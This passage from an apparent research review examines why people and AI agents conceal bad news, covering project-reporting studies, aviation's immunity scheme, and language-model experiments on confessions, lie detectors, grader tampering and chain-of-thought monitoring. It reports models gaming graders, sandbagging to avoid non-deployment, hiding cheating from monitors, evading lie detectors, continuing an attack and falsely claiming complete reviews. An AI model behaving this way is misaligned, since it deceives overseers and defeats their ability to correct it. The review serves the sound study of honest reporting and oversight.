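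This second problem matters for Kaufmann's most surprising result. After an optimistic report, the project's expected final profit margin three months later was about 3 points higher than after a report that matched the prediction. After a pessimistic report it was about 0.2 points lower, though the sign reversed in the second half of projects. Kaufmann suggests two explanations, which the data can't separate. Managers who reported green may have escaped interference from a steering committee that knew less than they did, which would mean that the executives were intervening badly and the managers had good reason to keep quiet. Or these managers may have been more competent and rightly confident, in which case many of the "optimistic" reports were accurate.

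### Experiments on punishment and discovery

In the billing example, silence benefits the agent if a takeover would be bad for it and discovery is unlikely. *Reporting bad news about software projects* (Tan, Smith and colleagues, 2003) describes matching experiments in the United States and Singapore that varied close counterparts of these two conditions: whether the organisation tended to reward or punish bad news, and whether someone could keep it hidden over time. The participants were 162 American and 192 Singaporean professionals taking evening classes for a master's degree.

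Both conditions affected people's willingness to report, but Americans responded more to reward and punishment, while Singaporeans responded more to whether the news could stay hidden. Tan and colleagues attribute this to American individualism and Singaporean collectivism, though the two groups of evening students also differ in other ways. An overseer can therefore encourage reporting in two separate ways, by responding more gently to what people report or by making news harder to hide, and one may work well on people who hardly respond to the other.

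*Reporting bad news on software projects* (Keil, Im and Mähring, 2007) studied the fear of losing face. In the comparison of Americans and South Koreans that *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes, being able to blame an outside supplier for the trouble made the Americans more willing to report it, but not the Koreans. People in the more collectivist culture were also more inclined to hide bad news for a long time if they thought this would give the team time to fix the problem. In another of the experiments, participants were less likely to report a problem if it was their own fault or if they still had time to correct it. The finding about time fits the billing example, in which a strict takeover rule suppressed early warnings before desperate ones.

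In experiments of this kind, participants read about a troubled project and say whether they would report it. Their jobs are not at stake, and it is easier to say you would speak up than to do it. But survey evidence is consistent with the experimental results. In *The Silent Treatment in IT Projects*, Korzaan and Brooks (2015) found that the negative consequences people expected from reporting predicted how inclined they were to report. The relationship held for both men and women but was stronger for men.

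Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory experiment in which one player could disclose information to a second player or withhold it. Economic theory predicts that players in such a game will rarely withhold information. Suppose that a project's health is a number from 1 to 5, that a manager can reveal the number or say nothing but cannot lie, and that the manager wants the overseer to think it is high. A manager with a 5 will reveal it. The overseer then knows that silence means 4 or less, so a manager with a 4 will reveal that too, and so on down to 1. If the overseer is fully sceptical and treats silence as the worst possible news, managers will almost never stay silent.

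The participants did not get that far. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react. Their expectations were right on average, because many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An engineer who reads "migration in progress" as neutral news makes the same mistake, and the remedy is to learn afterwards what the agent left out. Even a sceptical engineer has a harder task than the receivers, because they knew that the sender had information to disclose, while she may not know that the agent ran any tests.

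### Scrutiny that leads to evasion

Audits should help if a greater chance of discovery encourages honesty. Keil and colleagues studied audits in one US state government, where an oversight board reviewed large computing projects. The board could withdraw a project's certification, which would prevent the state controller from releasing its money. The researchers conducted 118 interviews with 95 people connected with nine projects or with the board. They found misreporting in eight of the projects, although the board rated all but one of the nine as green when the study began.

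Little of the concealment involved outright lies. One supervisor knew his project's training programme could not be finished by the deadline. The monthly reports included the figures that proved this, but he did not flag it as a risk, and the auditors did not notice. One team met its release dates by putting less into each release than it had promised. Another moved unfinished work into a "phase 2" and "phase 3", each small enough to fall outside the board's remit.

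The project that Keil and colleagues describe most fully was a public safety system that had already cost more than $25 million. Its managers had come to expect humiliation at the board's open meetings, so they answered only what they were asked. When an official asked one manager whether he had a schedule showing which counties would get the system next, he said no, because he knew the order of the counties but did not yet have dates. The state's chief technology officer soon phoned the agency. Auditors took such answers for deceit or incompetence and asked more questions, which confirmed the managers' view that candour would be used against them. The researchers call this a "self-reinforcing cycle of distrust". The board eventually withdrew the project's certification and certified only a planning process.

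The billing example shows how an audit can cancel its own benefit. Doubling the chance of discovery raised the highest safe share of takeovers from one third to two thirds. But if the new auditors also questioned everyone who reported trouble, and this lowered the agent's payoff by 0.1 each time, the safe share would drop back to one third.

Nine projects are too few to show that scrutiny generally backfires, and some of them suggest otherwise. One team had paid out half of its supplier budget but received only a tenth of the promised functions. Its reports changed after the auditors threatened an external audit at the agency's expense, and the auditors later eased off. The team that invented the extra phases was under little scrutiny. In the one project without misreporting, managers had agreed with the auditors on what a report should contain. *Biased project status reports* (2009), a survey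 of 91 professionals working on systems for government agencies, found that bias was more likely in projects that lacked controls. Managers in Keil and colleagues' study resented scrutiny they saw as unfair and of no use to their projects, so the quality of an audit may matter more than its intensity.

### Warnings that executives ignore

An overseer can also discourage reports by doing nothing about them. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* calls a reluctance to hear bad news the "deaf effect" and suggests it is one reason troubled projects continue for so long.

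HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, had severe problems when it opened in October 2013. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* cites press reports that an outside consulting firm had given a clear warning in late March, six months before the launch, and that senior White House officials had heard about it in April. Some members of Congress said they were still being told in September that the project was on track.

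Auditors told Keil, Smith and their co-authors that executives often played down or ignored audit findings. In an experiment with 60 students, the credibility of the person reporting bad news influenced whether participants considered it relevant. A follow-up study found that warnings were more likely to be ignored when they came from people who, unlike auditors or risk managers, had no official role in raising them.

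The agent in the billing example is trying to keep its task, so an overseer who reads its warnings and does nothing does not deter it from reporting. A project manager is often in a different position. Writing a warning takes time and may harm the manager's reputation, and the only benefit may be the chance of getting help. If help never comes, the manager loses that reason to report. A policy of seldom intervening can therefore encourage reports from those who fear losing control but discourage those who want help from reporting. An overseer can serve both groups by responding to reports with help that leaves the reporter in charge.

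### Aviation's limited immunity

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport struck a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. It soon recognised that pilots would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked the space agency, NASA, to collect the reports. NASA knew aviation and did research on human error, but it had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began under NASA in 1976, with FAA funding.

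FAA rules prohibit the agency from using a report to NASA as evidence against the person who filed it, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will waive the fine or suspension for someone who reported the event to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years. Even when it waives the penalty, the FAA can still record the violation.

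NASA's handling of the reports supports these promises. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Analysts first look for reports of crimes and accidents, which they pass on to the authorities with the name attached. For other reports, they may telephone the reporter to clear up details. They then date-stamp the strip and send it back, so that only the reporter has proof of having filed. Before a report enters the public database, they remove names and generalise details, such as dates, that might identify someone. If a report reveals a continuing danger, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the people who can correct it but does not tell them who reported it.

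A pilot therefore gains by reporting even if the FAA never learns of the violation, because the strip gives protection in case it does. Kaplow and Shavell's rule, described earlier, lowers the fine for confessing to match the expected penalty for staying silent. The US system goes further by removing the fine for honest mistakes, while those who stay silent still risk the full penalty.

Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own errors risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports. A change in the law that year made reporting compulsory and confidential. The authorities could no longer punish people for what they reported, except in cases involving accidents, deliberate harm or the use of alcohol or drugs, but they could punish a failure to report. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, published in 2004 by a working group of the Global Aviation Information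 Network, the country's air traffic control service, Naviair, received 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from about 15 a year. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

### What report counts can show

Danish controllers can't have become 65 times as careless in a year, so the increase must come mostly from greater willingness to report. It is less clear why they became more willing, because the law removed the punishment for reporting, introduced one for not reporting and guaranteed confidentiality at the same time. The law probably also widened the range of events that people thought worth reporting. The smaller rise in reported near-collisions is therefore a better guide to candour than the rise in total reports, because what counts as a near-collision is less open to interpretation.

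The number of reports depends on how much goes wrong and what share of it people report. Suppose a hospital harms 100 patients a year and its staff report 14 of the cases. If the hospital later harms only 60 a year but staff report 30% of cases, the count rises to 18. Someone who saw only the reports would conclude that the hospital had become more dangerous. A falling count could likewise mean less harm or less reporting, and an organisation that rewards managers for reducing the count gives them a reason to suppress reports.

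To tell the two apart, investigators need an independent count, which in medicine they can get by reading patients' records. Classen and colleagues did this at three US hospitals for a study published in *Health Affairs* in 2011. One method of review found 354 cases of harm from treatment in 795 records. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had captured four. In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that hospital reporting systems captured 14% of the harm to patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

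The inspector general also asked why harm went unreported, and found that in most of these cases hospital staff had not regarded what happened as something to report. Unreported cases of a kind that staff usually did report made up only about a quarter of all the harm. Immunity can't do much about the larger group, since nobody conceals an event they consider normal. For those cases, staff need a clear list of what to report, much like the agreement between managers and auditors in the one candid project that Keil and colleagues studied.

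### Which causes apply to AI agents

The experiments directly varied two causes, punishment for bad news and the chance to hide it. Both have close equivalents for AI agents, and neither depends on fear or embarrassment. Højmark and colleagues found that at least some models respond in this way. In their experiments, models broke promises of honesty far more often when taught that graders reward finished tasks.

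Confusion about what to report also affects AI agents, perhaps more than it affects people. A nurse knows roughly what colleagues regard as harm, but an agent with no instructions about what to report has to guess whether a skipped file or a failing test is important enough to mention. An overseer should check whether the agent had any reason to think she wanted the information before she treats an omission as concealment.

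Concerns about career, saving face and loyalty are more doubtful as motives for AI agents, which have no promotion to lose. But language models learn from text written by people, including a great deal about employees who soften bad news for a powerful boss. A model might imitate those employees when its instructions describe a project as the chief executive's favourite, even if no reward depends on doing so. An experimenter could test this by changing only the description of the person who will read the report.

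The cycle of distrust would also take a different form with AI agents. A project manager remembers being questioned in public last month, while an agent that keeps no notes could learn to be evasive only through training. The people who receive agents' reports, however, can react as the executives and auditors in these studies did, by misreading silence, answering evasion with more questions and ignoring warnings from sources they do not trust.

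Aviation's example is the hardest to apply to AI. NASA can promise that a report will not hurt the pilot because a separate agency imposes the penalties, whereas an AI developer usually controls both the reporting channel and the training. Removing the name from a report protects one pilot among many thousands, but it does not protect a model if the developer uses the anonymous reports to decide what to train out of it. A protected channel for a model is one where nothing it discloses lowers its reward or brings a penalty. The developer therefore has to keep what the model reports there from affecting its reward for the task, as developers have attempted by training models to confess separately.

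Timing also limits the comparison, as it did with Kaplow and Shavell's confessions. Pilots write to NASA after landing, and an agent given immunity for past mistakes could still lose its current task.

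## Training experiments on language models

An AI developer can decide how a disclosure affects a model's reward. In some training experiments, a model lost reward when it revealed its misconduct or when a detector caught the misconduct. In others, disclosure did not reduce the model's reward, and in OpenAI's work on confessions it earned a separate reward. These experiments used different models and tasks, so comparisons between them are only rough.

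### Penalties for what a detector catches

In 2025, as Hochberg recounts, OpenAI found that models penalized over a prolonged period for revealing an intention to cheat kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention. Penalties don't always have this effect. When Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models against a lie detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, some became honest while others learned to lie undetected.

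The 65,000 practice exchanges resemble status reports. In one, an app's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest answer describes the incident, and the dishonest one denies it. Simulated reviewers preferred the lie unless the detector, a probe of the model's internal activity, had flagged it. An undetected lie was worth 2, an honest answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

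Suppose a model lies without regard to the detector, which catches a share *D* of the lies. A lie then scores 2(1 − *D*) − *D* = 2 − 3*D* on average, so honesty should score higher once *D* exceeds one third. In practice, models trained by reinforcement learning still lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than roughly 70 to 75% of lies. The models tried several answers to each question and learned which ones scored well. They came to favour the lies that the detector missed, so its average catch rate no longer applied to the lies they told.

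Cundy and Gleave also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from a fixed set of paired answers and never tries its own. These models lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors. Three of the trained models illustrate the pattern:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught before training | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
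| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The outcome of reinforcement learning also depended on how strongly training held the model to its original behaviour. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the model almost never lied under a strong constraint, but told undetected lies about 90% of the time under a weak one. The strength of the constraint mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. Developers could raise the detection rate from about 68% to about 91% by letting the detector wrongly flag 1% of honest answers instead of 0.1%.

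Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, keeping strong restraint, and keeping another monitor out of training to check for evasion. They are unsure whether the results apply to the largest models, because detectors tend to work better on larger models, but those models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. The models they tested had at most 8 billion parameters and had already been trained to be honest. They counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted the information the model had been given, and not if it left out the incident, so the results are better evidence about overclaiming than about withholding.

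Penalties also worked in an Anthropic experiment included in Hochberg's survey of such studies. A classifier penalised cheating on coding tasks during training, which prevented both the cheating and its spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. The cheating was easy to detect, so the model had little chance of being rewarded for it.

### Penalising flagged attempts or dropping them

A developer can also drop a flagged attempt from training, so that it neither strengthens nor weakens any behaviour. An openly released experiment compared dropping flagged attempts with penalising them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a flaw that let the model tamper with the grading. Without safeguards, the model found the flaw in every run, and after training it exploited the flaw on 79% of test problems.

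The penalty was as large as the reward for a correct solution. Both methods worked with a monitor that made no mistakes, with tampering ending at about 0% when flagged attempts were penalised and 0.9% when they were dropped. Penalties were more reliable when the monitor made mistakes. Across all the monitors tested, tampering rose above 20% in four runs that dropped flagged attempts and in one that penalised them. But penalties also applied to honest solutions that the monitor had flagged by mistake, which harmed the model's programming slightly more than dropping them did.

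Dropping an attempt does not train the model against habits related to the tampering. Even with the perfect monitor, the model increasingly tried to tamper in solutions that were correct anyway. Mistakenly dropping many honest attempts also leaves fewer to learn from, so any tampering the monitor misses has more influence.

The type of mistake a monitor made also mattered. One monitor read the model's internal activity and was right about 80% of the time during training, yet penalties based on it eliminated tampering. Penalties based on a monitor that was right 90% of the time, but made random errors, left tampering at an average of 15%. In runs where tampering took hold, monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. That suggests the model was learning to evade them, but three runs of each kind are too few to be sure.

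Neither method rewarded the model for admitting that it had tampered. A developer who wants fewer bad attempts has some reason to prefer penalties, at least with a good monitor, but the experiment doesn't show how either method would affect the model's reports.

### When nothing rewards a report

Reporting can also decline when disclosure carries no penalty, as happened in the Avalon-M1 experiment described in the first section. Zarov and colleagues tested ten successive versions of the model in three staged emergencies, running each emergency 30 times per version. In one, agents could take control from a committee of humans. In another, engineers were asked to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, other agents pressed the agents being tested to join a cyberattack.

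| Scenario | What counted as reporting | Step 50 | Lowest point | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | Runs in which an agent alerted an inspector or the committee | 100% | 7% or less, from step 100 | 7% or less |
| Doctored safety report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38%, at steps 165–170 | 53% |
| Cyberattack | Runs in which an agent alerted the evaluators | 77% | 0%, from step 186 | 0% |

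The agents kept refusing to take part. None took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of engineers refused to sign at every stage. The agents also continued to recognise the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, reporting had fallen to 0–3% of runs by step 150, but some agent still considered alerting the evaluators in at least 97% of runs up to step 180. That share began to fall only at step 186.

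During the same training, agents communicated more within their teams, and the share of runs in which they reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%. They had therefore not become less communicative in general, which fits Zarov and colleagues' suggestion that reporting fell because it went unrewarded.

The recovery in the safety report scenario is harder to explain, because telling the regulator earned no reward, like the other kinds of reporting. Reporting in that scenario returned to 68% at step 190 and then fell to 53%, and the change over the whole of training was not statistically significant. Zarov and colleagues had no matching single-agent run on the same tasks, so they can't say whether the shared reward contributed to the decline. They plan to reward agents for reporting to outsiders, which would test their explanation directly.

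If they are right, an overseer who only promises not to punish bad news may still hear less of it over time. An agent rewarded only for finishing the task gains nothing from the time it spends on messages to outsiders.

### Confessions with their own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward disclosure directly. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its answer. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

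A separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty, checking whether the list is complete, whether the assessment is accurate and whether the model mentioned its uncertainties. This score affects only the confession's reward, so the model keeps the reward for its answer even if it admits to cheating. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement to an anonymous tip line that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds.

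Judges make mistakes, so a model might learn to fool the confession judge as well as the one that grades its answers. Barak and colleagues argue that the model will usually get more reward by confessing. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader has the higher expected reward. Suppose also that a false denial would fool the confession judge 50% of the time. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than 50% of the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying, even though the confession judge is no harder to fool than the grader.

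Models should tend to confess to cheating because explaining how they cheated is much easier than solving the original problem. Confessions are also easier to judge, since the judge can check one admitted fault instead of searching the whole answer for hidden ones. Barak and colleagues expect the most flagrant misconduct to be the easiest to confess because the model can supply the best evidence of it.

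Bottman and Oblomkov base their proposed threshold, described in the first section, on a similar comparison of payoffs. Developers can use it to check, before training, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test whether the threshold holds for larger models or open-ended tasks.

### What confession training achieved

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to make some wrong answers look correct, and the judge caught fewer of the failures as training went on. The confessions still became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. A model can easily admit that it missed a word limit, and even a poor judge can then confirm the admission.

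This is the best evidence that a model can learn to exploit a judge in one output while becoming more candid with the same judge in another. But the researchers did not repeat the run without the confession reward, so they don't know how candid the model would have been without it.

OpenAI reports that, on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of its answers, for instance, it would have failed to confess 11% of that misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes almost all these failures to confess to genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions also worked when the model gave its answer without written reasoning.

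In a later analysis of a somewhat improved version, Barak and colleagues sorted confessions by how clearly they admitted the misbehaviour. The best ones named an objective the model had failed to meet and said the misbehaviour was the reason. Others mentioned the misbehaviour only as something the model was unsure about, left it out or denied it. On most tests, training increased the share of the best confessions when the model had misbehaved. It made little difference to confessions about good behaviour, which were mostly accurate already.

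The model's confessions got worse on a test of sandbagging. The test included a warning that the developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, the model more often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases. The omission still matters a great deal to an overseer, because a confession that mentions only the wrong answers is true but leaves out that the model could have answered correctly.

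Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In many of their tests, a monitor that read confessions detected less than one that read the reasoning, though in some cases adding confessions helped. Most of those tests looked for the influence of a hint or a bias, which the model has no particular reason to mention in a confession. Because confessions follow a set form, they may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

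### Confusion, imitation and subtle misconduct

The results show that confession training can produce better reports, but they don't yet show that it can stop a model from deliberately concealing things. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training, and when OpenAI's researchers examined its failures at that stage, they found no case of deliberate omission. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answers but weren't meant to make it lie about them afterwards. Training may therefore have made its confessions more thorough, which would still be useful, without making it any more likely to reveal something it would otherwise deliberately hide.

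When a model leaves something out of a confession, it is hard to tell whether it was confused or unwilling to report it, because accidental omissions look much like deliberate ones. A model could describe deliberate tampering as an innocent mistake, or fail to mention it in a way that looks like an oversight. A judge that can't detect the tampering in the answer can't detect that the confession is incomplete either. An honest admission gives the judge something specific to check, but a claim that nothing went wrong is as hard to check as the answer itself. Friedl and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, raises the same difficulty for any judge whose mistakes a model can predict.

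When misconduct is subtle, a model may also be more likely to earn the full reward by staying silent. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some tampering if the model says nothing, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest account of it and marking it wrong. The model then earns the full reward 99.9% of the time if it stays silent, but only 95% of the time if it confesses. A model could also list a few trivial faults and receive a high score for completeness, because the judge doesn't know what is missing.

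Developers could add a bonus for the most serious fault that the model admits and the judge confirms. In this example, the bonus would need to be just over 5% of the ordinary reward. If the judge could follow the honest account only 20% of the time, the bonus would need to be about four times the ordinary reward, and a bonus that large might encourage models to invent faults. OpenAI's researchers are instead exploring judges that use more computation than the model they assess, and heavy penalties for models that leave out any tampering or judgement call. A model can report an action without knowing whether it was acceptable, so developers can require it to mention doubtful cases without first deciding what it should have done.

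### Other ways to train self-reports

*Self-report fine-tuning* trains the model's ordinary answers and has no separate confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. Their training included false first answers followed by honest corrections. When they trained only on honest reports, without the false answers, the benefit disappeared because the models had already been honest in those reports and there was no dishonesty to correct.

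Training on cases where a model would otherwise lie seems more effective. A team at Anthropic raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test that differed from the training examples. Three of the five used models that the researchers had trained to lie about particular facts.

The same team also tried giving models a separate output for honest statements, which was never trained to be dishonest. This did no better than general honesty training, and the models often told the same lies there as in their ordinary answers. Removing penalties for disclosures may therefore not be enough to make a protected channel work. The same weights produce both outputs, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other.

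*Split Personality Training* addresses part of this problem with an add-on set of weights that developers switch on when they want a report and switch off while the model does its ordinary work. Training these weights therefore can't change how the model performs its tasks. In the confession method, honesty training and task training adjust the same weights, so each could in principle interfere with the other.

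A model may also leave something out because it can't describe what it has learned. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training models to avoid certain ingredients raised their compliance from 4% to 90%, but their average score for listing their constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The drop is small in absolute terms because the models scored poorly even before training. The finding still matters for confessions, which begin with a list of the instructions the answer should have followed, because a model that can follow a rule but not state it will leave the rule off that list without trying to conceal it.

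### When confessions have consequences

OpenAI asks for a confession after the model has given its answer, so the model can't lose the task by admitting trouble. A status report arrives during the work, and an overseer may act on it. None of the experiments described here tested what happens when an overseer takes over a task because of an admission and the results are then used in training, but the incentives suggest where problems could arise.

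Suppose a confession judge gives a reward of 1 for each confession it accepts as truthful. It accepts an honest confession 80% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time, so honesty earns the agent 0.3 more on average. If the overseer takes over after every honest confession, and this lowers the agent's task reward by 0.3, as in the billing example, honesty and denial earn the same. With a slightly less accurate judge or a larger loss from takeover, denial would earn more. Scoring confessions separately from the task does not help if training then counts the lost task reward against the decision to confess.

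Developers could credit each reward only to the output that earned it. If an honest confession led to a takeover, this would reduce the reward for the work but not for the confession. Training would still favour work that leaves less to confess. The agent might learn to avoid misconduct, as the developers want, or to work in a way that leaves it poorly informed when it later confesses. To avoid this, developers could exclude attempts that ended in a takeover from the task reward, or let a copy of the agent finish the work in isolation and reward it for the result.

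Confessions can also affect later models through the data developers keep. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts and confesses in 90 of those. If the developers remove the confessed cheating before they train the next model, it learns from 910 attempts, which include ten cases of unconfessed cheating but no examples of a model admitting to cheating. The developers could instead keep the 90 attempts but train only on the confessions in them, so that the next model learns to admit cheating without learning to cheat.

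Developers face a similar danger when they choose among versions of a model. The version that confesses to the fewest faults may have behaved better or may have hidden more, and developers need an independent count of the faults to tell which. Later models might also learn from published accounts how developers used earlier models' confessions. Højmark and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about its grader can change how honest it is, even when the actual reward stays the same.

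### The accidental grading of reasoning

A model's chain of thought can disclose misconduct without anyone asking for a confession, provided that the model has no reason to make its reasoning look good. OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading this reasoning during reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company revealed that it had broken the policy by mistake. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought and "RL" for reinforcement learning.)

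An automated search found that graders could see the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of the Instant and mini models. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic had made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, graders saw the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

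OpenAI had shown a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whose reviewer agreed with most of the analysis. The reviewer examined evidence that seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on graders' scores, and that a general measure of how much monitors could learn from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

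This evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but a small effect on rare disclosures could have gone undetected. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer imagines that in 0.1% of those attempts, or 15 in every million overall, the model's reasoning mentioned a desire for power and the grader lowered the score. Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The general measure wouldn't change, even though the developers would have lost the evidence they most wanted.

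This is difficult to rule out because the amount of training is so large. Graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree about 3% of the time because their instructions differ, so OpenAI's comparison might miss a 1% effect from seeing it. The reviewer guesses that a training run might cover ten trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A 1% effect on 1.5% of those tokens would equal directly grading the reasoning in 1.5 billion tokens, more than in almost any published research on how quickly such grading does damage.

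OpenAI had run its own experiments on this question. All but one exposed more attempts to grading than any released model had experienced, and they did not substantially change the features of reasoning that OpenAI examined. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those features, but points out that rare admissions of bad motives might respond differently. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused, and estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed such disclosures.

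A ban on grading reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. The reviewer thinks other causes could matter more, such as training on earlier models' output or spillover from grading final answers. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) later found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its visible reasoning, and that better pretraining makes models more capable without written reasoning. Both findings rest on indirect measures, but they suggest that monitors will learn less from reasoning as models improve, even if nobody penalises what it reveals.

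### Flagged attempts and broken tasks

OpenAI now separates some of its monitoring from reward. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of automated review that alert people who can intervene. To keep training from favouring concealment, OpenAI does not change the rewards of training samples that these monitors flag. According to Hochberg, the flagged samples also remain in training.

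The detection rates from the worked example in the learning models section show what this policy achieves and what it costs. The monitor there caught 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating. Suppose that successful cheating earns 1, that the average attempt earns 0.5 and that training strengthens or weakens a behaviour in proportion to how far its reward is above or below that average. Leaving aside the small costs of cheating and concealment, the average effect on each kind of cheating is:

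| What the developer does with a flagged attempt | Effect on open cheating | Effect on concealed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves its reward unchanged | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Drops it from training | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| Removes its reward | −0.4 | +0.2 |

If the developer leaves rewards unchanged, the model gains nothing by concealing its cheating, but training strengthens both open and concealed cheating. Removing the reward discourages open cheating most but gives concealment its largest advantage, 0.6. Dropping the attempt has effects between these two. A developer who leaves flagged rewards alone must therefore stop the cheating another way, for example by using the monitor's findings to repair the tasks that reward cheating.

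The policy is also harder to apply when someone stops a flagged attempt early, because the attempt can no longer earn the ordinary reward for success. If it counts as a failure in training, the intervention becomes a penalty, even if the developer didn't intend one.

OpenAI's plan to reward models for identifying broken tasks, described earlier, addresses a different part of the problem by letting an honest agent earn reward when it can't succeed. The new graders also assess how a model completed a task. Hochberg notes that if the graders lower the reward when they detect misconduct, they will impose the same kind of penalty that OpenAI avoids when its misalignment monitors flag a sample. The two policies are compatible, but only the monitors can provide an independent check on what the graders have taught, because they don't affect the reward.

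Agents must also learn that stopping will earn them credit. In the Hugging Face incident, most agents already had the answer the test required, some for days, but OpenAI found that many continued the attack because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. An agent that is similarly mistaken about the reward for reporting a broken task may keep working on it long after a report would have earned more reward.

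## Tests of what finished agents report

Most overseers work with an agent only after its training is over. Researchers test these finished agents by comparing their reports with a record of what happened. In most of these tests, nobody threatens to take the task away, so the results show how agents report without that threat.

### Incomplete reviews with nothing at stake

Smyth and colleagues used OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review jobs, to separate overclaims, omissions and admissions. The jobs included auditing a billing service's code for security flaws and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model could take in all the files at once. The prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to hide anything.

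A file counted as opened if the agent saw at least one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient measure, the twelve models left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the user, either by claiming a complete review (52.8%) or by not mentioning that it was incomplete (27.5%).

Every model gave a misleading report in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In each of its incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 either admitted that it had not read everything or claimed that it had. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in 54 it did not mention the unread material. An auditor who looked only for false statements would therefore catch every misleading report from Claude Opus 5 but miss most of those from Grok 4.6.

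Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files and recorded how many each agent missed:

| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Skipped files and kept quiet about it | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 77% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. They missed more because they had read less, not because of the claim itself. Agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 2% of the rest. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users at least knew that more checking was needed.

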